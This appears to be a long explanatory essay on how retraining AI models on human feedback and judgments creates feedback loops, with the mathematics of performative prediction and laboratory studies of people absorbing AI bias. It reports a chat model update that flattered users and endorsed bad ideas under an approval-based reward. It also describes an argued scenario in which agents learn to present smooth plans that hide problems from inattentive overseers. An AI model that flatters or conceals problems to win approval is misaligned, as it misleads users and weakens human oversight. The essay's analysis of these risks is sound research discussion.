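*When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the term "model feedback loop" for loops like the clinic's, in which new training data depend on decisions that people based on earlier predictions. In an outcome feedback loop, those decisions change what happens to the patient, as in the intensive-care simulation by Adam and colleagues.

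An outcome feedback loop can also make good predictions look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. If the hospital follows up with a high-risk patient and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a mistake. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 patients with some heart condition return within a month if left alone, but only 10 if a nurse phones them. The first model learns from accurate records that the risk is 40 percent and flags these patients, so the nurses phone them. The next model learns from equally accurate records in which only 10 percent came back, so it no longer flags them. The nurses stop phoning, and the return rate rises to 40 percent again.

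In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated clinicians who responded to a model's warnings that patients might die and saved some of them. The simulation used data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often the clinicians acted on a warning and how well the treatment worked. The researchers then retrained the model once on the resulting records and set it to catch 90 percent of deaths. Its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alarm, fell by 9 to 39 percent.

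A hospital's use of one model can also degrade the data for other models it builds later. When Vaid and colleagues built a mortality model from records of a period when simulated clinicians were using a kidney injury model, the mortality model's specificity was 8 to 15 percent lower.

The two simulations suggest that retraining can make a model worse whether clinicians' reliance on it harms patients or helps them. The clinicians whom Vaid and colleagues simulated didn't become worse at anything, and their decisions saved lives. So a model's deterioration after retraining is not in itself evidence that the doctors' judgment has declined. To find out what went wrong, a hospital would need to know which predictions the doctors saw and what they did in response. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record this information to keep building useful models.

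### User approval

The makers of chat models ask people more directly for a judgment, namely which reply they prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns these preferences into a reward in four steps:

1. The chat model writes two or more replies to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one, or rates each of them.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each reply a score. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.
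4. The chat model writes a great many practice replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

People see only a small sample of the model's replies. The reward model extends their preferences to the rest, including any tendency to favor replies that merely sound right. After the new model is released, users react to its replies, and the developer can use those reactions to train the next reward model.

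*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what they think the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Ordinary users supply ratings too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after release because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a small user trial, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly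 off.

This is probably the clearest public example of users' approval making a widely used model worse. But the users who clicked thumbs-up had not necessarily lost any judgment, since people enjoyed flattery before chatbots existed. The correction came quickly because the flattery was blatant and users complained. A model that had become only a little too confident might have stayed in use. Paid raters can also counteract sycophancy. According to Cox, OpenAI's contractors are now training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

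AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as changing a piece of software, collect another kind of approval when they pause to ask the user for permission to continue, as they often do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these approvals could create a feedback loop. An alert overseer reads the agent's plan and may refuse it, but one who has already approved dozens of plans that day is more likely to accept any plan that reads well. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals carries even less information. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer rewards approval but wants correct work that someone has checked.

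Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and offer an argument for it, not a measurement. A simple example shows how it could depend on how often people check an agent's plans. Suppose the agent can present either a plan that points out a problem or a smoother plan that hides it. People who check the plans always choose the first, and people who only skim them choose the second nine times out of ten. If people check 80 percent of the time, the plan that points out the problem wins 82 percent of the comparisons, so training favours it. If they check 30 percent of the time, it wins only 37 percent, so training favours hiding the problem. Training switches from favouring one plan to the other when people check about 44 percent of the time.

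The effect of inattention depends on how people choose when their attention lapses. If they choose at random, the better option still wins more often than not, and the model learns the right preference more slowly. One contractor who has trained models for several companies told Cox that they chose at random or sometimes deliberately picked the worst reply. Random choices from such a person do less damage than the choices of many tired people who all prefer whatever sounds fluent.

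Some evidence supports parts of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. In such cases, the developer could not tell from the ratings that anything was wrong.

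Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that judging a page of search results is far easier than keeping track of an agent while it acts. That seems right, but bad approvals also have consequences that developers can use as feedback. If someone approves faulty code, the program may crash, and the user will complain. A developer who rewards agents for work that still functions a month later has a signal that doesn't depend on how tired the user was when approving it. The loop should therefore be most dangerous where mistakes come to light late or harm someone other than the user. Developers have not made public how far they train agents on permission clicks, as opposed to only tracking them.

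### Ordinary speech and writing

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, before a developer trains it on people's ratings. AI can influence that text even when people write every word themselves. Xu and Malkin cite research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that people have become more likely to use words that language models favour, such as "delve". The research used recorded speech, which can't be pasted from a chatbot, though a speaker can read out a script that a chatbot wrote.

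People can adopt a new word, such as "delve", without changing their opinions, and a model that learns the word from them learns nothing false. A more worrying possibility is that AI changes the opinions people express as well as their style. Velutharambath and colleagues cite one study in which even light editing by a language model altered a text's meaning and voice, and another in which AI help made different authors' writing more alike. People who ask a chatbot to polish a product review may publish a view slightly different from their own, which a later model would learn as a human opinion.

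No study seems to have traced such a shift the whole way from a model into people's opinions, then into public writing, and then into a later model. This would be very hard to do because web text reflects the influence of many models along with everything else that changes how people write. So far, the evidence on this route shows that people adopt AI's wording, but it shows little about their judgment.

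The change in wording makes AI use harder to detect in paid work. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. According to Cox, contractors who review their colleagues' work instead look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. As people pick up AI's style, more workers who wrote everything themselves will produce text with these signs.

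### How much training still depends on people?

Human judgment matters less where a computer can check the answer. Running code shows whether it works, so a model can learn programming by trial and error without human opinions. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes software as the exception at a time when the industry feared that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work.

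The Chinese company DeepSeek described the same division in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that reasons through problems step by step. It rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics and for code that passed tests. For general helpfulness, which no program can verify, it used reward models based on preferences. Even with code, people usually decide what the tests should cover, and a program can pass them all and still be very hard to maintain.

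Developers can also replace the human rater with another AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare replies according to a short list of written principles. They used its choices to train a chat model to be harmless, but still used human ratings to train it to be helpful. A model doesn't get tired as a human rater does, but it has learned from human text, and often from human ratings, so it may repeat old errors of judgment without anyone noticing. Mitchell and colleagues see the move towards AI feedback as one more reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models.

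Leading developers don't publish how much of their training relies on automatic checks, AI feedback and people, but spending suggests that the human share is still substantial. According to 科技迷M, AI companies have paid billions of dollars to have professionals define good work in their fields, and Mercor says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. No objective test can determine whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. The journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* do essentially editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate. The work of OpenAI's contractors includes judging whether ChatGPT's tone is suitably warm.

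Many of these professionals now do more than rate answers. 科技迷M describes Katya, who lost her content marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions a user might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer, followed by a detailed list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A grading model can then apply the list to any number of answers without further human input.

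This makes each human judgment count for more, because a careless criterion affects every answer the grading model scores with it, rather than one comparison among many thousands, as a careless rating would. If Katya's colleagues had asked a chatbot to draft their criteria and approved the draft because it read well, the chatbot would have helped set the criteria used to train its successor.

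## What does the mathematics of retraining predict?

However human judgments reach a developer, the developer fits a model, releases it, gathers data that the release has changed, fits the next model, and repeats the cycle. Under some assumptions about how people respond to a model, mathematicians can prove where this cycle leads. Their results range from reassuring to bleak, and much of the difference comes from whether they assume that a model changes what people think when they are not using it.

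### Predictions that change their own data

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the data on which the model is later trained and judged. Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea its current mathematical form in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work since then by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, traces the name to philosophy, where saying "I apologize" performs an apology instead of describing one. Similarly, a navigation app that predicts light traffic on a road can send so many drivers there that the road jams. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

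The theory needs only a few symbols. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) stands for the cases and labels that arise once the developer has released model θ. Mathematicians call the rule that links each model to its data the distribution map. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a case z. Retraining then picks the model with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

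θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A model is a stable point if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is an optimal point if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would produce.

A stable point need not be optimal. Suppose that 10 percent of a group of borrowers default if the bank charges them low interest, and 30 percent if it charges high interest. If the model predicts 30 percent, the bank charges high interest, 30 percent default, and retraining changes nothing. A model that predicts 10 percent is just as stable, because the bank then charges low interest and 10 percent default. The bank's records would match whichever model it started with. But outcomes are easier to predict under the second model, whose average squared error is 0.09 instead of 0.21.

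*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with a single stable point whose loss can exceed the lowest possible loss by any amount. In another example, methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest loss. Finding an optimal point is much harder than finding a stable one, because the developer has to know how people would respond to unreleased models.

"Optimal" here also means only that a model predicts the outcomes it helps to cause with the lowest possible loss, whether or not those outcomes are good. If the bank charged so much interest that everyone defaulted, a model that predicted certain default would never be wrong, so no model could have a lower loss.

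### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Their condition compares three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data shift when the model changes. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε units.
- Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model. If γ is large, the data pin down the best model firmly.
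- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If β is small, slightly different data cannot pull the model very far.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, because each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When that number is below one, retraining leads to the same stable point from any starting model.

The heart patients from the last section show what happens when this condition fails. Their return rate was 40 percent if the model didn't flag them and 10 percent if it did, so successive models alternated and no stable point existed. A tiny change in predicted risk around the flagging threshold moved the return rate by 30 percentage points, so no finite ε describes the response.

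Suppose instead that the nurses phone patients more often when the predicted risk is higher, so that each predicted percentage point lowers the actual return rate by 0.6 points. A model that predicts 40 percent leads to a rate of 40 − 0.6 × 40 = 16 percent. Successive models predict 40, 16, 30.4, 21.8 and 26.9 percent, and the predictions eventually settle at 25 percent. The condition holds because the sensitivity is 0.6, which is less than γ/β, which equals 1 for squared error. The 25 percent prediction is correct for patients whom the nurses phone as often as they would for a predicted risk of 25 percent.

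These results may not fully apply to the clinic's loop, because the basic theory assumes that people have no memory and respond to each model as if it were the first they had seen. Doctors who have worked with a model for years may have picked up habits from it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on every model released so far, as a listener's taste might depend on years of music recommendations. But it uses a weaker kind of stability, which requires only that no single fixed model would have had a lower loss than the sequence of models on the data that arose.

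These definitions also leave out the ground truth, since the loss compares a model's predictions only with the recorded labels. If those labels are diagnoses that doctors made after seeing the model's suggestions, a stable model is one that agrees with those diagnoses. A clinic could therefore have a stable model and still miss the same kind of pneumonia every year.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

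The convergence guarantee assumes that the developer sees an outcome for every case. But a bank has repayment outcomes only for the applicants it lends to. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that a bank that retrains its model only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the stable point as the model allows. This can happen even if the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

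The proof uses a bank with two kinds of applicants. Nine in ten belong to group A, one in ten to group B, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has one adjustable number, and raising it makes the model more confident that group B will repay and equally confident that group A won't. If the bank saw everyone's outcomes, it would set the number to zero, which gives both groups an even chance, because a higher number would add more error for group A than it removed for group B. But if the bank starts with the number slightly above zero, it lends only to group B, every borrower repays, and retraining pushes the number as high as it can go. The model then gives group A the lowest chance of repaying that it can, and because the bank never lends to group A, it never gets the data that would correct the model.

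The example is extreme because the model is too simple to learn that everybody repays. A more flexible model might avoid this mistake, but it would still have no data about group A. A clinic that orders laboratory tests only when its model flags something would have a similar gap in its data, because it would never test the patients whose pneumonia the model missed.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that the bank should assume the worst about rejected applicants, within limits. If similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, the accepted ones show roughly how the rejected ones would have done. Of the methods they tried in a lending simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, this one stayed closest to the model a bank would reach if it knew every applicant's outcome. A method that reused data from earlier rounds without such limits did no better than simply retraining on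 accepted applicants.

The bank needs to know how quickly the chance of repayment changes from one applicant to a similar one. In their main simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that the bank knew this value, though using one 50 percent too high or too low made little difference to the results. But a bank with a strict cut-off can't learn the value from accepted applicants alone. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random, so even this repair depends on some information that the model did not select.

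### The stable signal

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee covers models with a fairly weak influence on their data. A video platform's model decides which videos people see most prominently, so it strongly influences what they watch. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that retraining can still settle in a predictable place if some part of the data, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the deployed model. On a video platform, the stable signal might be the quality of each video.

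Let s be the stable signal for a particular case and fₜ the current model's prediction for it. Hardt assumes that once people have responded to the model, the average label for that case is

a·s + b·fₜ

where a is the strength of the signal and b is the strength of the model's influence. A developer who minimises squared error would predict exactly this average. Hardt also includes regularization, a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. For each case, training therefore finds the number y that minimises

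(y − a·s − b·fₜ)² + δ·y²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + δ)·y = a·s + b·fₜ, so the next model's prediction is

fₜ₊₁ = (a·s + b·fₜ) / (1 + δ)

Each new model is a weighted sum of the stable signal and the previous model. The signal comes in afresh every round, while retraining multiplies whatever remains of the first model by b/(1 + δ). If b is positive but smaller than 1 + δ, the first model's contribution fades away, and the predictions converge to

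a·s / (1 + δ − b)

It doesn't matter if the model also changes which cases turn up, as long as every kind of case still appears sometimes, because training fits the prediction for each case separately.

Developers normally use regularization to stop a model from memorizing noise in its training data. Here it keeps the predictions small, so their effect on the next labels cannot compound. Since the developer chooses δ, regularization can in theory overcome a positive influence of any strength.

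For example, two videos might have qualities 2 and 1, while the first model ranks them in the wrong order by predicting 1 and 2. If a is 1 and b is 3, the model's influence is three times as strong as the signal. Without regularization, the next predictions are 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 and 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, then 17 and 22, and the worse video always stays ahead. With δ set to 6, the predictions become 0.71 and 1.00, then 0.59 and 0.57, and converge to 0.50 and 0.25. The better video moves ahead after two rounds and stays ahead.

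The final predictions are a quarter of the true qualities. Hardt describes retraining as converging to the signal's direction but not its value, which means that the ranking and proportions are right but the numbers are wrong. That is enough to decide which video to show first, but a doctor usually needs to know whether a patient's risk is 5 percent or 20. A developer who knows b can correct the scale, and Hardt shows that b can be inferred from successive models under ideal conditions, which could also help to detect the loop.

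Hardt describes clicks that depend 90 percent on a platform's ranking and 10 percent on quality, and concludes that retraining eventually settles on quality. With those weights and no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth of its original size. That would take 22 days for a platform that retrains daily, but 22 years for a clinic that retrains once a year, and the clinic's doctors would be using faulty models in the meantime.

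Shrinking the predictions also helps only if people respond to their size. If only the ranking matters, a platform could halve every prediction without changing what anyone sees. In that case, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to that of the stable signal, however strong the positive influence, unless the first model was the signal's exact opposite.

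The ranking can be wrong if the model's influence varies from case to case. Suppose one video has a quality of 2 and gains nothing from a high prediction, while another has a quality of 1.5 and gains half a minute of viewing for every minute predicted. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and at 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, so the worse video ranks higher. This happens because the model's influence adds to the viewing time. If the influence instead replaces part of a person's own judgment, as when a doctor relies on a suggestion, uneven influence only makes some errors fade more slowly than others.

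Hardt extends the argument to language models that learn from a mixture of real text and text written by earlier models. If 90 percent of each training set is synthetic, every round leaves 90 percent of the previous gap between the model and the real text. Any constant share of real text eventually closes the gap, but keeping all the old data makes this much slower. If a tenth of each new batch is real and nothing is discarded, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

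These calculations assume unlimited data. With no real text, Hardt's model stays the same, but actual models lose rare things by chance in each finite sample, which is how model collapse begins. The calculations also assume that earlier models have not changed the source of the real text.

For the mathematics to hold, the stable signal must be independent of the model, but it doesn't have to be accurate. In the clinic, the signal might be the doctors' unaided judgment, including any mistake that most of them make. On a video platform, it might reflect people's weakness for sensational titles as much as their appreciation of quality. If so, retraining would remove the first model's peculiarities but preserve people's own mistakes and weaknesses.

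### What happens if people move too

Much depends on the signal staying fixed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose doctors estimate the size of tumours. Working alone, they overestimate by 2 millimetres on average, while the clinic's first model overestimates by 10. Each recorded estimate is a weighted average, with 80 percent of the weight on the model's answer and 20 percent on the doctor's own, and the clinic trains the next model on these records.

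If the doctors' unaided bias stays at 2, the second model has a bias of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The third has a bias of 7.12, and later models approach the doctors' bias of 2 because the doctors' unaided judgment is the stable signal. This is Hardt's recursion with a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and no penalty.

Now suppose that the doctors also learn from the model, and that in each round their unaided bias moves a fifth of the way toward the current model's. In the first round, it rises from 2 to 3.6 while the model's falls to 8.4. The third model then has a bias of 0.8 × 8.4 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 7.44. In every round, the doctors gain as much bias as the model loses, so the two biases always add up to 12 and both approach 6.

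In the final case, the doctors still learn from the model, but a tenth of the weight in each label comes from true outcomes, such as measurements made after surgery. The rest of the label is the same blend as before. The second model's bias is 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56, and both biases eventually shrink to 0.

| Bias in millimetres | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
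| Doctors don't change: model | 10 | 8.40 | 7.12 | 6.10 | 2.86 | 2 |
| Doctors don't change: doctors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doctors learn from model: model | 10 | 8.40 | 7.44 | 6.86 | 6.02 | 6 |
| Doctors learn from model: doctors | 2 | 3.60 | 4.56 | 5.14 | 5.98 | 6 |
| Doctors learn, a tenth true outcomes: model | 10 | 7.56 | 6.09 | 5.18 | 3.07 | 0 |
| Doctors learn, a tenth true outcomes: doctors | 2 | 3.60 | 4.39 | 4.73 | 3.95 | 0 |

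The final bias of 6 is the average of the two starting biases and doesn't depend on tumour size. If the first model's bias had been 20, both would have ended at 11. After ten rounds, the doctors and the model agree to within a twentieth of a millimetre. A clinic that judged its model by how often the doctors agreed with it would see steady improvement, while the doctors' own estimates became three times as biased.

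Hardt's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its reassuring result holds only if the model does not affect the stable signal. The signal can drift over time for other reasons, such as changes in patients. To show that the first model's influence fades with retraining, Hardt compares two runs that start from different models but receive the same sequence of signals. If doctors learn from the model, a worse first model also produces a worse signal, so the comparison no longer works.

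Whether people's unaided judgment moves this way has to be tested, and the answer probably differs between tasks. Vicente and Matute's volunteers kept making an AI's mistakes after its advice stopped, but they had practised an unfamiliar task for only a few minutes. No one has measured how far experienced doctors move toward a model in a year. If they moved only a twentieth of the way in each round of the illustration, instead of a fifth, both biases would end at 3.6.

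In the illustration, true outcomes correct the bias, but slowly. The doctors' bias first rises, peaking at about 4.8 in the fourth round, and takes 40 rounds to fall below 1. Their willingness to learn from the model eventually helps. If their bias had stayed at 2, the same share of true outcomes would have reduced the model's bias only to about 1.3, because the doctors would have kept adding their own error to the labels.

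Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a similar two-way pull across a whole population. In their model, each person starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of information about some fact, and no new information arrives later. In every round, people average the beliefs of those they listen to and mix in the output of an AI system. That output moves partway toward a weighted average of people's current beliefs. Everyone eventually holds the same belief, a weighted average of what people believed at the start.

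The AI has no error of its own in this model, so it can change only how much each person's information counts. The best result would be the plain average of everyone's starting information, and Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether the AI brings the final belief closer to that average. They consider a majority and a minority who each listen mostly to their own group. The majority's beliefs therefore already count for too much before the AI arrives, and an AI that gives them even more weight moves the final belief further from the average. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and both groups rely on the AI equally, this is certain to happen once more than 80 percent of the training weight goes to the majority.

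Developers could try to compensate by giving the minority's beliefs more weight. This can help when the groups are moderately separated, but it may overcorrect when they mix freely, and it fails when they hardly talk to each other. Developers rarely know how separated the groups are or how much each relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that improve the final belief across a range of these conditions. They prove that such weights exist if the AI updates slowly, but that above a certain speed there are essentially none. An AI that updates quickly is trained on beliefs it has just influenced, and it passes their distortions back to the people who hold them.

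An AI can fail this demanding test and still help a particular society whose habits its developer knows. Fast retraining is also not always harmful. In the tumour illustration, retraining more often would dilute the first model's error before the doctors had absorbed much of it, and both the doctors and the AI would end up below 6. The population model also starts from information that is unbiased on average. If most people share a misconception, pooling their beliefs perfectly would still preserve it.

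Acemoglu and colleagues find that using a separate AI system for each topic, trained on people with first-hand information about it, improves beliefs on every topic. Replacing these systems with one general system makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. This result partly reflects the generous assumption that each specialised system learns only from people who know something about its topic, and that those people rely on it more than others do.

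### When reliance grows with use

So far, people have relied on the model to a fixed degree. In practice, they are likely to rely more on a tool that does better than they do. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe how this could interact with a loss of skill. Let q be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, r the share of tasks they hand to an AI, and A the AI's skill. The two quantities change over time t as follows:

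dq/dt = q(1 − q) × [(1 − r)(1 − q) − Δ·r·q]

dr/dt = κ·r(1 − r) × [(1 − q)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, practice on the remaining tasks raises skill, and delegation lowers it at a rate set by Δ. In the second, reliance grows at a speed set by κ when the person's expected error is larger than the AI's. The factors q(1 − q) and r(1 − r) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

If r stays fixed, skill settles at a single level. With Δ = 2, for example, someone who always delegates a fifth of their tasks keeps two thirds of the maximum skill. If r responds to performance, almost everyone ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation, depending on where they start. With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, a person who is exactly as good as the AI becomes fully dependent if they begin by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If the AI and the person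 both have skill 0.8, that threshold falls to one ninth. A better AI makes dependence more likely because independent work takes longer to look worthwhile.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that this tipping point follows from the model's equations, whereas Wu, Kang and colleagues only asserted theirs. They did not fit the equations to data on human learning, so it is unclear whether the tipping point exists in people. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that, in the model, anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse with access to it than without. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people who practise without AI improve until they are perfect, and so overtake any imperfect AI. In a variant where people also learn by studying the AI's answers, the dependent state remains, but people keep some skill.

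The model of AI dependence in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) is based on bacteria that live inside a host and lose the genes for whatever the host provides. In the model, people who have lost nearly all of an ability need more sustained practice to recover it than most institutions would plan for. The evidence from colonoscopy gives no reason to expect such a severe loss in experienced doctors, though it covers only a few years.

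In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, the AI's skill doesn't depend on its users, so there is no feedback loop through retraining. If that loop were added, Hardt's condition for language models suggests that growing reliance on AI could keep a language model from converging to the right result by shrinking the share of real text in its training data too quickly. The share can fall over time, but the sum of the shares over all future rounds must grow without limit.

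The same algebra applies to the doctors' share of the tumour estimates. Suppose their unaided bias stays at 2, but their share of each label halves every round as they come to trust the model, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on. These shares add up to only 40 percent no matter how many rounds follow, so the model's bias levels off at about 7.2, down from 10, even though the doctors are still as good at measuring tumours as they were at the start.

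## What happens when parts of the loop are run in the laboratory?

The tumour illustration used an invented number for how far the doctors' unaided judgment moved toward the model's, and the outcome depended on that number. Two research teams have tested parts of the loop with real people. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on people's slightly biased answers and found that new people who worked with it developed a larger bias. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, found that people tended to improve on an AI model's answers, which suggests that retraining on the improved answers would produce better models.

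### A beginner's mistake comes back larger

In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, 50 people each judged 100 arrays of faces, and a network was trained on their answers. Half of the arrays were actually "more sad", but people gave that label to 53 percent of them, and the network gave it to 65 percent of new arrays.

The people's bias came largely from inexperience. They called 57 percent of the arrays sad in the first quarter of the session and 52 percent after that. The network learned from the whole session, so the first quarter supplied more than half of the surplus "sad" answers in its training data. Discarding each person's first 25 answers would have left much less bias in that data.

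Fifty new people then judged 150 arrays alone and another 300 with the network. On each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They changed their answer 33 percent of the time when the network's differed from theirs and almost never when it matched.

Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's answer for that array. Anchoring on the network's answer therefore can't explain a bias in them. When people worked alone, they called 49.9 percent of the arrays sad. With the network, their first answers were "sad" 56.3 percent of the time on average, rising from 50.7 percent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 percent in the last. By then the rate had risen about three quarters of the way from 49.9 percent to the network's 65 percent. The experiment ended there, so nobody knows whether it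 would have risen further.

Glickman and Sharot say that the network amplified people's bias, which is slightly loose. These people had also leaned toward "sad" at first, but they had lost that bias with practice before they encountered the network. The bias then came back stronger than before. Glickman and Sharot didn't test them after the network was gone, so it is unknown whether they would have lost the bias again. Vicente and Matute's volunteers did keep making an AI's mistakes for a while after its advice stopped.

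### Why the network exaggerated

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so noisy, meaning they often varied for reasons unrelated to the faces. To test this, they trained it again on labels they made themselves. One set was correct except that they had switched 3 percent of the labels to "sad". The other was random, with the same surplus of "sad" labels.

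| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Surplus of "sad" labels | Network's accuracy | Network's surplus of "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random, with a 3% tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The same 3-point bias toward sad stayed at 3 points when the other labels were accurate, but grew to 50 points when they were random, which means that the network called every array sad.

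This happens because training rewards a network for matching the labels. If the labels are random and 53 percent of them are "sad", the faces don't help predict them. A network that answered "sad" at random 53 percent of the time would match 50.2 percent of the labels (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47). One that always answered "sad" would match 53 percent, so training pushes the network to do that. With the nearly clean labels, only 6 in every 100 happy arrays have the wrong label, and the network does far better by using the faces. People's answers lie in between, because the faces help predict them, but when an array is hard to classify, the overall tilt toward "sad" can decide the network's answer.

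This explanation depends on the network having to choose one answer. A network that reported probabilities could give every array in the random set a 53 percent chance of being labelled sad, which would reproduce the bias without increasing it. In the clinic, a model that always displays either "pneumonia" or "no finding" might therefore exaggerate the doctors' shared bias more than one that displays a probability, even if the clinic trained both on the same records.

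The face labels were also very noisy. Only one participant saw each array, so each label was one person's impression of a half-second glimpse. If several people judge each case and the developer combines their answers, some of the noise cancels out.

### Does it matter that the answers come from an AI?

People also influence one another, so Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. Fifty people saw the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new arrays on their own. They called 54.8 percent of these sad, which was not significantly more than the first group had. Another 50 people then worked with this second group's answers, as others had with the network's, and did not become measurably more biased.

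This comparison can't show whether people trust machines more than each other, because the people in the all-human chain saw a tilt of only about 5 points, while the others saw one of 15. To separate the effect of trust from that of the larger tilt, the researchers ran the experiment twice more with false descriptions of the source. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant. The other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

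| Actual source of the answers | What people were told | Switched when they disagreed | Average rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People switched more often when they thought the answers they saw came from an AI, about twice as often if the answers were really the network's and nearly three times as often if they were really human. The effect on their first answers is less clear. The bias grew fastest when people saw a real AI's answers and knew it, and both the answers themselves and how they were described affected how quickly it grew. But each group had only 50 people, so the order of the two middle rows may be due to chance.

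The group that saw human answers labeled as AI called 49.0 percent of the arrays sad in the first block and 54.6 percent in the last, about the same share as in the answers they saw. People can evidently learn a small bias from other people's answers if they believe the answers came from a machine. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants may have expected an AI to be better than people at the task. If so, it was reasonable to learn from the answers, but the network was only slightly more accurate than people. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the first group of people.

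### Good advice, bad advice and pictures

In a second experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn and always gave their own estimate before seeing the program's. One program was always correct, and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. The third made errors as large as the second's, but in both directions.

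With the biased program, people's estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The program with scattered errors did not significantly change bias or accuracy, so people learned the consistent error. The effects were larger in other groups of 50, who spent five blocks with a single program. People showed a bias of 5 points with the biased program and improved by 3.6 points with the accurate one.

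The improvement is the best evidence from these experiments that the loop could also improve human judgment. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the program was always right, so participants saw the correct answer after every attempt and would be expected to get better. No clinic has a model that accurate. The researchers also wrote the programs by hand rather than training them on human judgments.

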